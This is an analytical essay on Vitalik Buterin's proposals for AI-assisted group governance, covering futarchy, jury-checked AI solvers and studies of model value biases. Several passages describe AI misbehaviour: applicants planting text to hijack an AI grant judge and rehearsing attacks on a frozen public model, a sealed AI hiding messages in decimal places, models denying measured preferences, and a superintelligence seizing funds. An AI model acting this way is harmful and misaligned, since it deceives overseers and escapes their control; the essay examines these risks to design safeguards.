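# Vitalik Buterin's "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel"

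## The essay's argument against putting one AI in charge

Vitalik Buterin is a programmer and writer who co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement without a central owner). He was nineteen when he published the paper behind Ethereum in late 2013, according to the publisher's note to his essay collection *Proof of Stake*. In February 2025 he published "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel" on his website. The essay is about how groups such as governments, workplaces and DAOs make decisions. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group that manages its money and rules through votes and code on a blockchain.

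Buterin starts from a familiar complaint about democracy. Spreading power over many people protects a group from any one person's whims and lets the group draw on what many people know. But each voter has only a tiny chance of changing the result, so few study the question. Many don't vote, which makes the vote easier to attack, and many others copy an influencer they trust, which concentrates power in a few people again.

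Buterin proposes asking people for much less input and making each answer count for more. People would supply perhaps a few hundred bits of careful input, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. AIs would treat that input as the goal and make the vast number of decisions that follow from it. He adds the condition that no single AI gets this job, and that any AI, person or mix of the two can compete to do it.

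Buterin first asks why a group should not simply put one AI in charge. He then describes three alternatives: futarchy, where people choose the goal and traders predict how to reach it; distilled human judgement, where a small jury checks the work of competing AIs; and deep funding, the one that people have tried with real money.

### Handing one AI the keys

A group could easily put one AI in charge. It would write its members' wishes into a text file, give the file to a language model as standing instructions, connect the model to the internet, and give it control of the group's money and social media accounts. Buterin thinks this will be good enough for many purposes, and he expects many groups to try it. He objects only to using it to govern long-lasting institutions, where people who distrust each other must keep accepting decisions for years.

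Such institutions, he argues, need credible neutrality. A mechanism is the fixed set of rules by which a group turns its members' inputs into a decision, and it is credibly neutral if people can see, from its rules, that it favours nobody in particular. A scrupulously fair judge whose fairness nobody can check would not qualify. Buterin had set out four tests for the property in an earlier essay, and he now scores a language model 0 out of 4:

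1. *Nobody writes specific people or outcomes into the mechanism.* Training fills a language model with preferences about both.
2. *The code is open, and anyone can verify that it ran as stated.* A developer can publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, but nobody really knows what lies hidden in them.
3. *The mechanism is simple.* Buterin puts the information in a language model at tens of billions of bits, about as much as all American federal, state and local law together.
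4. *The mechanism seldom changes.* AI improves so fast that a group would have to replace its model every three months.

Someone has to choose each new model, and the essay warns that whoever does so may hold the real power, whatever the members wrote in the text file.

Zero is a harsh score, though. A group could pick one open-weight model, publish the exact file and the instructions, fix the randomness in its answers and rule that nobody may ever replace the model. Anyone with the hardware could then rerun a decision and compare the result. That arrangement would fully pass the fourth test and much of the second. The comparison with American law is also less damning than it sounds, since people have long lived under a body of rules that size. The difference is that nobody can look up the relevant passage of a neural network the way a citizen can read the one statute that affects them.

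Freezing the model causes a different problem. In September 2025 Buterin wrote on social media that if a group uses an AI to allocate funding, applicants will plant text in their submissions to turn the AI in their favour. Language models are generally vulnerable to this because they take in their instructions and the material they are judging as one stream of text, and can mistake one for the other. If the model is public and frozen, an applicant can download a copy and test attacks in private until one works, and the group has promised not to fix the fault. The group must therefore choose between a model that somebody upgrades, and therefore controls, and one that applicants can study for as long as they like. I think this supports Buterin's conclusion better than the score does.

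### Does a model favour particular people?

For the first test Buterin cites research from the same month. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether a language model's choices hang together well enough to count as a system of values. They tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of possible events. Each question presented two outcomes and told the model to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question 20 times, ten in each order, as Mazeika and colleagues explain in the version for the NeurIPS conference. They then gave every outcome an average score μ and a spread σ, chosen so that the formula

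P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

matched the observed choices as closely as possible, where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, the fitted scores predicted 92% of choices that the researchers had held back. For a simulated model that answered at random, the figure was 50.3%.

To compare lives, they offered outcomes of the form "N units of X", such as a number of lives in a given country, and fitted a curve to each country's scores:

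U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

The exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that scores as high as a given number in another. Since ln(1) is zero, the number of American lives that matches one Japanese life is, in the simplest case, exp((b for Japan − b for the US) / a for the US). Because of the exponential, a modest gap in scores can become a large multiple of lives. For GPT-4o, the rate was roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. Nigeria ranked highest of the eleven countries, followed by Pakistan and India, and the United States ranked last. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

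The main published challenge is that the original comparisons offered no neutral answer. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the same eleven countries in every pairing and in both directions. On a four-point scale with no middle option, the model again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" in 100% of comparisons, and every country scored exactly 0.50. Khan and colleagues conclude that answers like these result largely from how researchers ask the question. They averaged ratings instead of computing exchange rates, so they reproduced the direction of the original finding but not the ten-to-one figure.

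Which result matters more depends on what the AI has to do. An AI dividing a budget can stay neutral by splitting it equally, but one that must pick between two applicants has no neutral option, so a bias that appears only under pressure could decide the outcome. However, the original question asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, and a model could read that as asking which piece of news is more welcome, not whom it would save. I don't think anyone should repeat the ten-to-one figure as a fact about how GPT-4o would act. Buterin's argument doesn't need the figure, because a group that cannot tell whether its AI favours somebody already lacks credible neutrality.

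The measurement problem persists in later work. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) compares the pay that models assign to people in different countries with national income. Under one prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave most countries $25, the highest figure allowed, so 98.1% of African countries counted as "overvalued" and near-identical treatment looked like a strong bias. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies forced choice to newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, but asks which countries they trust and whose growing influence they would welcome. It excludes refusals, so a model that declines to rank countries is not counted as neutral.

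Another experiment by Khan and colleagues bears more directly on the text file of instructions. They asked five leading models of the time to answer 180 opinion questions as people from a given country would, then compared the answers with those of real respondents in 15 countries. With a standard prompt, the average distance between model and human answers was 6.14 times the distance between the answers of different countries. With an automatically optimised prompt, it was still 1.94 times, so people from another country were on average a closer match than a model told to imitate the country in question. Imitating a nationality is harder than following written instructions, and today's models are much stronger, so the result may not fully carry over. It suggests that a group should check whether the AI has understood its members before putting it in charge.

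A defender of the single AI could answer that it could be trained to hold the group's values. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small open model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But the "citizens" were language models playing people drawn from US census data. Even with real citizens, somebody would have to convene the assembly and run the training, and they would hold the same position of power that worries Buterin in the case of upgrades.

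### Simple rules as the game, AIs as the players

Buterin proposes instead a game with simple rules and AIs as the players. He compares it to a market, where property rights are fairly simple rules, courts settle the unusual cases, and the intelligence comes from entrepreneurs. A player might be one language model, a swarm of them, or a person with an AI assistant, and the designer of the rules doesn't need to know which. The players can change every three months without any change to the rules. The rules can be short and open even if every player is secret and enormously complicated.

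The design relies on answers being easier to check than to find. Buterin gives the example of a sudoku, where filling in a hard grid can take an hour, but checking it only requires confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit once. In his scheme, solvers (any participants who propose answers for a reward) do the harder work of finding answers, and people check them.

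The comparison with sudoku makes the scheme look slightly better than it is. Two people who check a sudoku solution will agree on whether it is right, but two careful judges may disagree about whether a grant was well spent. Judging a proposed answer is still less work than producing thousands of them, though the advantage is smaller than with a sudoku. The choice of checkers also matters, because their judgments are opinions.

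The choice of jurors and questions can reintroduce a preference for specific people and outcomes. Anyone can verify a one-line rule such as "Fund whatever best matches the jury's answers." But if the founders pick a jury of their friends, or ask only about the kind of work they like, the rule will produce the result they wanted. This is capture, control of a decision process by people who bend it to their own interest, and a simple rule doesn't prevent it. Still, members can see the list of jurors and questions and argue about it, which they can't do with a preference hidden in a language model's weights.

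There is also the question of whether the players are really different from each other. Buterin expects an open market to contain many participants with different biases, and independent biases tend to cancel. Shared ones don't. If each player's bias has variance σ², and any two players' biases have correlation ρ, the variance of the average over n players is

σ²·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With 100 players whose biases are uncorrelated, the typical bias of the average falls to a tenth of one player's. If the biases have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to about seven tenths, and adding more players barely lowers it further.

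There is evidence that models lean the same way. Mazeika and colleagues compared the fitted values of each pair of models and found that more capable models resembled each other more, even across developers. Most of the models had similar preferences on 150 American policy proposals. The researchers suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. They also caution that the comparison is imperfect because each model may assume a different starting state of the world. The study measured preferences through forced choices, so it does not show how strongly the models' errors would correlate on the questions a funding jury would ask, which a designer would need to know.

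In September 2025, Buterin gave two reasons to prefer an open market, with spot checks by human juries, over one built-in AI. Outsiders bring a variety of models, and they have an incentive to find faults and correct them quickly. Convergence among models weakens the first reason. It affects the second less, because an outsider who notices that everyone else shares a bias can profit by correcting it. But this works only in cases the jury checks, and only if the jurors don't share the bias.

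### Control by one laboratory

In 2026 Buterin made similar arguments against the companies that build AI. Early in the year, according to the cryptocurrency news outlet Unchained, he objected to treating AI as a sprint towards artificial general intelligence and called for systems built around privacy, transparency and human control. In March, in *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (Buterin, 2026), he criticised the vision of vast data centres "that are copies of the same thing".

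Buterin's longest answer to the idea of one trusted laboratory is *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander published on 28 November 2026. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that people at an AI company who believe it is recklessly building something that could end the world should quit and say so publicly. Alexander opposes making that the main strategy, although he still supports a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander wants to keep room for what he calls Plan C. In Buterin's summary, the safety-minded companies race ahead and widen their lead. On the brink of dangerous superintelligence, they pause together and put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible, then release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up.

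Plan C would put a single AI in charge of the whole world, with the laboratory upgrading it. Buterin's objection is moral and draws on Alexander's own older writing. Alexander had praised logical debate as an asymmetric weapon, one that works better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Buterin argues that racing to build the most powerful AI works equally well for anyone who believes they are the good guys. He sees little practical difference between Plan C and openly nationalist calls for America to dominate AI, though Plan C is much more thoughtful in tone.

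He also doubts that the plan would work. The plan assumes that people can align a superintelligent system and that the leader can stay in control during a frantic race, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). If several laboratories followed it at once, each would see the others as a threat. Most of humanity would have no legally binding claim to the gains, as EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) also reports. Buterin would rather spread defensive tools widely and keep open-weight models available. He also suggests a "transparent sandbox", which would physically split a model's weights across several jurisdictions so that no single organization could easily control them all.

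Alexander's side has a serious reply, which is that if reckless companies will race whatever anyone else does, a careful company that gives up its lead may leave the decision to them. Nobody can recall open weights after their release, and Buterin claims only "medium confidence" in his view. His February 2025 design doesn't settle the dispute, because it was meant for players who have to obey the rules. A DAO can refuse to pay a solver that cheats, but that wouldn't stop a superintelligence strong enough to seize the money.

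## Futarchy, where people choose the goal and traders predict how to reach it

The oldest of Buterin's three alternatives is futarchy, a form of government proposed by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In 1999, he described the kind of market it needs, and he soon named the system futarchy. His short manifesto, *Futarchy*, divides the work of government between elected representatives, who define and manage a measure of national welfare, and speculators, who bet on how each proposed policy would change that measure. If the betting clearly favours a policy, it becomes law.

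Hanson observes that nations often adopt policies that hurt nearly everyone, even though some people at the time know better. Putting those experts in charge wouldn't help for long, because they might serve themselves and would soon stop being the relevant experts. With a betting market, nobody has to identify the experts. People who know little either stay out or lose money, and anyone who spots a wrong price can profit by correcting it. Hanson cites orange juice futures that improved on government weather forecasts, and markets that beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales. But those markets forecast a single future, while futarchy requires traders to compare two, only one of which will happen.

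In Buterin's version, the traders are the solvers, and they may be AIs. People choose the measure, which he calls M, correct it when somebody games it, and later report its value. M could be the price of a DAO's token, the number of monthly users or members' happiness as reported in a survey. Buterin considers the human task easier because measuring M is simpler than predicting how a plan would affect it.

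### How prices become a decision

Suppose a group must choose YES or NO on a plan. Buterin's version uses three markets. Traders bet on whether the group will choose YES, on a claim that pays M dollars if it chooses YES and nothing otherwise, and on a claim that pays M dollars if it chooses NO and nothing otherwise. The price of either M claim mixes two things:

price = chance of the decision × forecast of M given that decision

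Dividing each claim's price by the chance of its decision gives the forecast of M under that decision. For example, if YES has a 0.4 chance and the claims on M after YES and after NO cost $48 and $66, the forecasts are 48/0.4 = 120 for YES and 66/0.6 = 110 for NO. The group therefore chooses YES, even though the NO claim costs more.

A trader who thinks 120 is too low can buy the YES claim for $48 and cover that price by selling 120 tickets at 40 cents each. Each ticket pays $1 if the group chooses YES. The trader breaks even if the group chooses NO and gains M − 120 if it chooses YES. Hanson calls this a called-off bet, a bet that counts only if a stated condition comes true.

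Dividing the price by the probability magnifies small pricing errors when one decision looks unlikely. If NO has only a 0.02 chance, a forecast of 110 corresponds to a price of $2.20. An error of 20 cents would raise that forecast to 120 and produce a tie with YES. Such low probabilities can easily arise when the rule is automatic, because traders can see which side is winning as the deadline nears, and the other side's chance falls towards zero.

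### The forecast may not be the plan's effect

The main objection to futarchy applies even if every price is accurate. Suppose a plan has no effect at all. M will be 120 if times are good and 80 if they are bad, with equal chances, whatever the group decides. The people who make the decision have private news about which it will be. They adopt the plan 80% of the time in the good state and 20% of the time in the bad one. The correct forecasts are then

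YES: 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 80 = 112
NO: 0.2 × 120 + 0.8 × 80 = 88

Traders who bet at these prices break even on average, so nobody has a reason to correct the prices. But a group that treats the gap between the prices as the plan's effect will conclude that a useless plan adds 24 points.

The blogger Anders_H made the general point in 2015 in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, using an example in which the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States is 2/7 whoever is made president, but differs when conditioned on who actually wins. The recent statement that drew the most attention, Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (June 2025), imagines a Tesla board that consults markets about firing Elon Musk. If the chair might secretly want to ruin Musk, firing him would be a sign that she will also damage the company in other ways. The forecast after a firing could therefore be low even if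 a new chief executive would do better.

Dynomight argues that letting the market make the decision doesn't remove the problem. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The group will flip whichever coin has the higher-priced contract, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund everyone who bet on the other coin. Coin A is slightly better, but if traders expect someone to reveal coin B's nature before the market closes, a contract on B is worth nearly a dollar, because its holder wins if B always lands heads and gets a refund if it always lands tails. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes how Bolton Bailey tried this on the prediction site Manifold. Traders bid B far above A, but the prices were right by the close, after Bailey had revealed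 which kind of coin B was.

In the comments on Dynomight's post, So8res replied that the argument works only for traders whose own bids don't trigger the flip. Someone who pushes coin B into the lead without new information about it can no longer count on a refund and should sell. By this account, traders may overprice options that are unlikely to win but still price the best one highest at the end. Dynomight answered that traders hold different beliefs, and that each learns something when a market wins. So8res gives a good reason to expect the last bids to be more honest than the early ones, but doesn't prove that they will be.

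### How far Hanson's replies succeed

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), Hanson accepts that the bias exists but denies that it is fundamental. He traces it to information that arrives after traders set prices but before somebody decides. To close that gap, he proposes that people who know what the deciders know should be free to trade, and that the group should announce the moment of decision just before it comes. In the example of the useless plan, insiders who traded on their news would move both forecasts to 120 or both to 80, and the false advantage would disappear.

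Dynomight described a harder case, in which the market closes on a random day and news about coin B may or may not arrive before then. Hanson concedes that the distortion in this case can last until the decision. He would hold a separate market just before each possible closing time, with "wait" as a third option. This works in theory, but it requires more markets, each with enough traders to give a sensible price.

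In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that a group would otherwise accept. For the useless plan, this does little if traders price M after any rejection. Random rejections are so rare that they move the forecast only from 88 to about 89. A reader of the post asked whether the market would need to depend on the decision being random. If it did, the forecast after a random rejection would be 112, the same as after adoption, and traders would correctly find no effect. But such a rejection would happen only 2.5% of the time, so the claim would cost $2.80, and a ten-cent error in its price would shift the forecast by four points.

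These replies answer the private-news objection fairly well when prices alone determine the decision at a known moment. They are weaker when people keep a veto, because people can then act on news that the traders lack. A group that wants people to stay in control will probably want a veto. Insider trading is also risky, because a decision-maker with a large bet may choose whatever pays.

A later post, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, applies the objection to markets that make the decision themselves, without relying on an outside complication such as a trick coin. Another, *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, describes ways to write a proposal so that the token trades higher if it passes, even though the proposal creates no matching value. Its remedies require human reviewers to screen proposals, which adds a job to Buterin's list that is harder than reading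 off a number.

### A trial with grants

In 2025, Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, tried a version of futarchy to choose which projects should receive grants of 100,000 OP, its own token. It measured success by growth in the dollar value of assets deposited with each project on the Superchain, Optimism's family of linked blockchains. Before the launch, Optimism explained that forecasters would buy UP tokens if they thought the current estimate for a project was too low and DOWN tokens if they thought it was too high. They used play money, with prizes for the most accurate forecasters. The five projects with the highest forecasts won grants, and Optimism's usual committee, the Grants Council, separately picked five from the same 22 projects.

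According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, the organisers counted 430 forecasters after removing 4,122 suspected bots. The market and the council both chose Rocket Pool and SuperForm, but differed on their three other picks. Over 84 days, the market's picks grew by about $32.5 million more than the council's. Most of that gap came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of selection. The market picked the two best performers among all the selected projects, but also the worst. With only three differing picks on each side, this is weak evidence that the market chose better.

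The forecasts were far too high. For the five winners they added up to about $239 million, while a council member put the actual gain at roughly $31 million. Traders used play money, so they had no reason to fear losing it, and the prizes were small compared with the grants. Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* lists 3,000 OP for first place and 10,000 OP in all. A project's supporters could gain far more by pushing up its forecast than by predicting well.

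The council member also called the council a poor comparison, because it had received little more than a list of names and would normally study detailed plans. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual process. The objection still limits what anyone can conclude about how experts compare with markets. It would have been useful to add a random selection as a comparison, as the member suggested.

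The trial also had a problem with cause and effect, because forecasters estimated how much a project would grow with a grant but not how much it would grow without one. A project that was already growing fast could therefore win money that made no difference to it. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* compared projects just above and below the cutoff, where the fifth and sixth had almost identical forecasts. Grants seemed to raise deposits, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysts accounted for each project's earlier trend. With five funded projects and 17 unfunded ones, the analysis could have missed a real effect.

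Choosing M turned out to be harder than Buterin's description suggests, because the number the organisers could easily read didn't always measure what people had in mind. Rocket Pool had the highest forecast, $59 million, and finished with $0 by the official measure. Optimism attributes this to confusion between deposits in Rocket Pool itself and use of the token it issues, which people can hold elsewhere. One participant also asked for the results in euros and in Ethereum's currency, since a dollar measure can rise merely because prices or exchange rates change.

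### Who reports the result

Someone must also report M honestly, and other people's money depends on the answer. Polymarket, a large prediction market, leaves many of its results to UMA, a separate system with its own token. Anyone can propose a result by putting down a bond, typically $750. If nobody challenges the result, it stands. If someone does and the dispute continues, holders of UMA's token vote, with votes weighted by the tokens they have staked.

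In March 2025, Polymarket traders were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April. *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* reports that the price of "yes" jumped from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although no official agreement existed. UMA's voters had settled the market as "yes". Users accused a large token holder of forcing the result. Polymarket said the result had gone "against the expectations of our users and our clarification", but refused to give refunds.

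It is clearer that the answer was wrong than that this was capture. The accused holder had about 1.3 million UMA tokens, worth over $2 million, and had begun buying them over a year earlier. The largest winner in the market made only about $55,000, according to *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*. UMA's supporters denied there was an attack. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, suggests how a vote can go wrong without a conspiracy. Voters have an incentive to side with the expected majority, so if a large holder visibly backs a false answer early, others may follow. At the time of the survey, the top 13 wallets controlled over 65% of the votes, enough to pass a result.

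In futarchy, whoever controls the report would also control the decision. In the earlier example, the forecasts were 120 for YES and 110 for NO. If traders expect the people who report M to add 15 points months after a NO, they will bid the NO forecast up to 125 now, and the group will choose NO. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the money at risk in 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets with the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. In 24 of them, the possible gain was larger than the value of the tokens. An attacker would have a stronger motive in a futarchy, because they might care about the decision as well as the bets.

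Most results are nevertheless easy to report. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,604 disputes across 159,447 proposed results, or about 1%. Liu and colleagues found that 54% of 3,323 decisions in UMA's voting records were that someone had proposed an answer too early. These figures support Buterin for ordinary questions, though an undisputed result could still be wrong.

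Markets that are hard to settle can be very large. In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace with Iran was stuck over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). An earlier market, with over $200 million in trades, depended on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy's dark jacket and trousers were a suit. By July 2026, traders' complaints had reached the courts in a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for settling bets was open to manipulation (Vigna, 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*).

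AIs could help people check the evidence. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave language models 259 disputed markets and told them to use only information from before the final ruling. The best model agreed with UMA 89.58% of the time. But UMA's rulings can be wrong, and a model that matched a captured vote would repeat its error. Giving one model the final word would also put a single AI back in charge.

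Liu and colleagues propose an appeal to a trusted reviewer, who could confiscate the tokens of voters who backed a false result. In their simulation, paying enough voters to check the evidence cost no more than about $120 for 99% of the markets that the system could secure, assuming each voter worked about five minutes on average. The group still has to trust the reviewer, however. Hanson anticipated part of this in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, which proposes that independent agencies measure welfare, with enough overlap and monitoring to deter corruption.

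Liu and colleagues exclude questions with no agreed answer, because a reviewer cannot fairly punish voters for getting those wrong. A group can avoid many such questions by choosing an M that anyone can look up, such as a token price. But members may care about things a token price leaves out, and the closer M comes to measuring what they want, the more room there is to argue about its value.

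## Distilled human judgement, where a small jury checks the work of competing AIs

Futarchy needs a number that can be measured later, and many decisions have no such number. No later event will show how much credit each of a thousand contributors deserved, or whether a comment broke the spirit of a forum's rules. In these cases, Buterin replaces the measured result with the considered opinion of a few people.

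Suppose a group has a million questions to answer. A jury studies about 100 of them as carefully as a court or a grants committee would, and jurors may use AI tools for research. Anyone else can submit a list of numerical answers to all million questions. The group scores each list against the jury's answers and finds the blend of lists that fits them best. That blend provides the final answers to all the questions, including those the jury didn't study.

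*Distilled human judgment reifying AI alignment*, a 2025 post by a member of the Ethereum Foundation's staff, compares this method to a teacher who has 1,000 assignments and time to mark only 100. Several AIs mark all 1,000, and the teacher's 100 marks determine which AI's marks count. The AIs' developers don't know which assignments the teacher marked, so their AIs have to mark all of them well.

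Buterin described an earlier version in November 2024, in *From prediction markets to info finance*. "Info finance" is his name for starting with a fact that somebody wants to know and designing a market to get it from people. In this version, which he credits to Hanson, a group opens a market on what a trusted but slow and expensive process would decide. The process runs in only 0.01% of cases, the same rate as a jury that answers 100 questions in a million. When it runs, traders win or lose according to its verdict, and otherwise the group can refund them.

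Small markets usually fail because nobody will do careful research to earn a few dollars. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) quotes, Buterin expected AI to make even markets with $10 of trading informative. The 2025 design removes the separate markets, so a solver submits one list and doesn't need anyone to trade against.

### Scoring the lists

A juror would struggle to say whether a contributor deserves 0.3% of the credit or 0.4%. Buterin suggests asking instead whether A or B deserves more, and how many times more. A list's error is then

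error = Σ ( ln(B's share / A's share) − ln(jury's ratio of B to A) )²

with one term for each comparison the jury made. Because of the logarithms, a ratio that is twice too high costs a solver the same as one that is twice too low.

Suppose three contributors, A, B and C, share the credit, and the jury says B deserves four times as much as A and twice as much as C.

| | A | B | C | B ÷ A | B ÷ C | Error |
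|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury | | | | 4 | 2 | |
| List 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 0.96 |
| List 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 6 | 2 | 0.16 |
| 25% list 1, 75% list 2 | 0.125 | 0.55 | 0.325 | 4.4 | 1.69 | 0.04 |

List 1 misses both answers by a factor of two, and each miss adds (ln 2)², or 0.48, to its error. List 2 gets the second answer right and misses the first by a factor of 1.5. The best blend is about a quarter list 1 and three quarters list 2, and the two solvers split the reward in the same proportions. List 1 earns a quarter of the money despite having six times the error, because its ratio of B to A is too low and list 2's is too high, so the two errors partly cancel in the blend. Paying solvers for what they add to the blend makes it harder for the single best model to take the whole reward.

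Buterin published a toy example with his essay, in which the user plays the jury and divides the credit for defeating Sauron in *The Lord of the Rings*. The best blend was 0.199 of Claude's list and 0.801 of DeepSeek's, and it fitted the jury's answers better than either list alone. This is limited evidence for blending, because a blend can use all of one list, so the best blend always fits at least as well as the best single list. To find out whether blending also helps on questions the jury didn't answer, a group would have to hold back some of the jury's answers and score the blend on those.

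The reward rule should also stop people from earning more by entering the same list more than once. If somebody enters list 2 twice, the two copies together still receive only 75%, since the second doesn't improve the fit. If a different person enters the copy, the group needs another rule, such as paying whoever entered first.

Partial copies are harder to deal with. Someone who could read both lists before the deadline might submit their average. Half of that average plus half of list 2 gives the same blend as before, so the copier could collect half the reward for adding nothing. Keeping the lists secret until the deadline would prevent this.

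Squaring the errors gives extreme answers a lot of influence. If a list treats two contributors as equal and a juror says that one deserves 100 times as much, that answer adds 21.2 to the error, about as much as 44 answers that the list misses by a factor of two. A later funding round used a Huber loss on the same log-ratios, according to a competitor, collinsaondongu, in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*. A Huber loss squares small errors but increases only linearly for large ones, which limits the influence of one eccentric juror.

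Gasquez, a participant, writes in *Deep Funding* that the choice of formula has a very large effect on who gets paid, and asks for a clearer process for choosing it. The formula is short and public, as credible neutrality requires, but few members could tell from reading it which projects it will help.

### Choosing jurors and questions

The jury's answers are useful only if a list that matches them is also likely to be good on the questions the jury didn't answer. Jurors know most about work close to their own, so letting them choose what to judge should produce better-informed answers. It also lets them favour their friends, and work that interests nobody may go unjudged.

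In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) measured this trade-off at the US National Institutes of Health, where committees of scientists review grant applications. Li identified reviewers who had cited an applicant's work, and judged the quality of projects by their later citations. Reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. Excluding the closely linked reviewers would have lowered the average quality of funded projects by about 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

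This slightly favours using experts as jurors. Other committee members can counter a reviewer who has a favourite, but a juror's answer may go straight into the scoring formula. As a compromise, a group could draw each juror's questions at random from the juror's own field and bar jurors from judging people they work with.

### Catching work that fools an AI

Random questions make favouritism harder, but they are a poor way to find rare fraud. Buterin expects some contributors to produce otherwise useless work that impresses an AI, such as large amounts of plausible code. In September 2025 he likened this to a fraudster wearing a suit to look trustworthy, as BitcoinEthereumNews' *Why ‘info finance’ is the future, not ‘AI governance,’ per Vitalik Buterin* reports.

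If 1% of entries are fakes of this kind, the chance that 100 random checks miss all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If 0.1% are fakes, the chance of missing them all is 90%, although a million entries would include 1,000 fakes. The jury would then need to check about 3,000 entries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A solver that falls for a fake loses nothing unless the jury checks that entry.

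Buterin's remedy is a paid challenge. Anyone can flag a suspicious entry, and the jury must then judge it. The person who flagged it earns a reward if the jury agrees and pays a penalty if it doesn't. Flagging makes financial sense when

chance that the jury agrees > penalty / (reward + penalty)

If the reward and penalty are equal, people should flag whatever they think is more likely than not a fake. If the reward is four times the penalty, they should flag anything with more than a 20% chance of being fake. Solvers would know that fakes are likely to reach the jury, so they would have a reason to build models that detect fakes. Buterin repeated the idea in September 2025, when he called for spot checks that anyone can trigger, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”*. A separate proposal for a prediction market, also titled *Deep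 Funding*, has judges examine projects whose prices swing widely or show signs of manipulation.

Challenges make the jury's questions a biased sample, so a solver that distrusts everything will score better than it should. The group could give challenged entries less weight in the score, but solvers would then have less incentive to get them right. Someone could also plant a fake and challenge it to collect the reward, so the reward must be smaller than the cost of planting one.

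### Using private data

Some questions require private material. A company dividing bonuses, for example, might want solvers to read its internal messages. Buterin suggests running the AIs where nobody can see what they read, and releasing only their full lists. The AIs could compute on encrypted data, or the data could be split among several computers so that none holds all of it. The AIs could also run on trusted hardware, a chip that seals off a program from the machine's owner and signs a statement of what it ran. Buterin thinks research is needed to make any of this efficient enough.

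Sealed hardware may already require little extra computation. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that used such hardware to evaluate an AI model. The pilot's report put the extra computation at under 5%, citing measurements by the chip company NVIDIA, and found that most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. However, the pilot needed only one GPU. Google's own services also signed and verified the hardware's statement, so members of a DAO who distrust each other would have to agree to trust Google.

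The plan also excludes human solvers, because they would have to see the data. People could still build the AIs, but no human solver could look at the private material and notice a mistake that all the AIs share. The jury would be the only human check, and its members would need access to the material behind their questions. Even a sealed AI can leak private data if it outputs a list of a million numbers, because it can hide a message in the last decimal places. Rounding the numbers would reduce that risk.

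### Bribing a juror

Buterin argues that designs like this one make corruption less profitable through what he calls incentive smoothing. It has two parts, named after properties of a good cipher. *Diffusion* means that no single vote has a large effect on any one person's interests. *Confusion* means that a vote's effect on those interests is hard to work out.

The example with A, B and C shows both diffusion and confusion. Suppose A bribes the jury to say that B deserves only twice as much as A, instead of four times. The best blend is now about 69% list 1, and A's share rises from 12.5% to about 17%, a gain of about $44,000 on a budget of $1 million. The bribe also causes confusion, because it raises C's share from 32.5% to about 37%, though the false answer wasn't about C. To see diffusion, suppose instead that the jury had made each of its two comparisons 50 times, and A had bought just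 one of the 100 answers. A's share would then rise only to about 12.6%, a gain of around $900.

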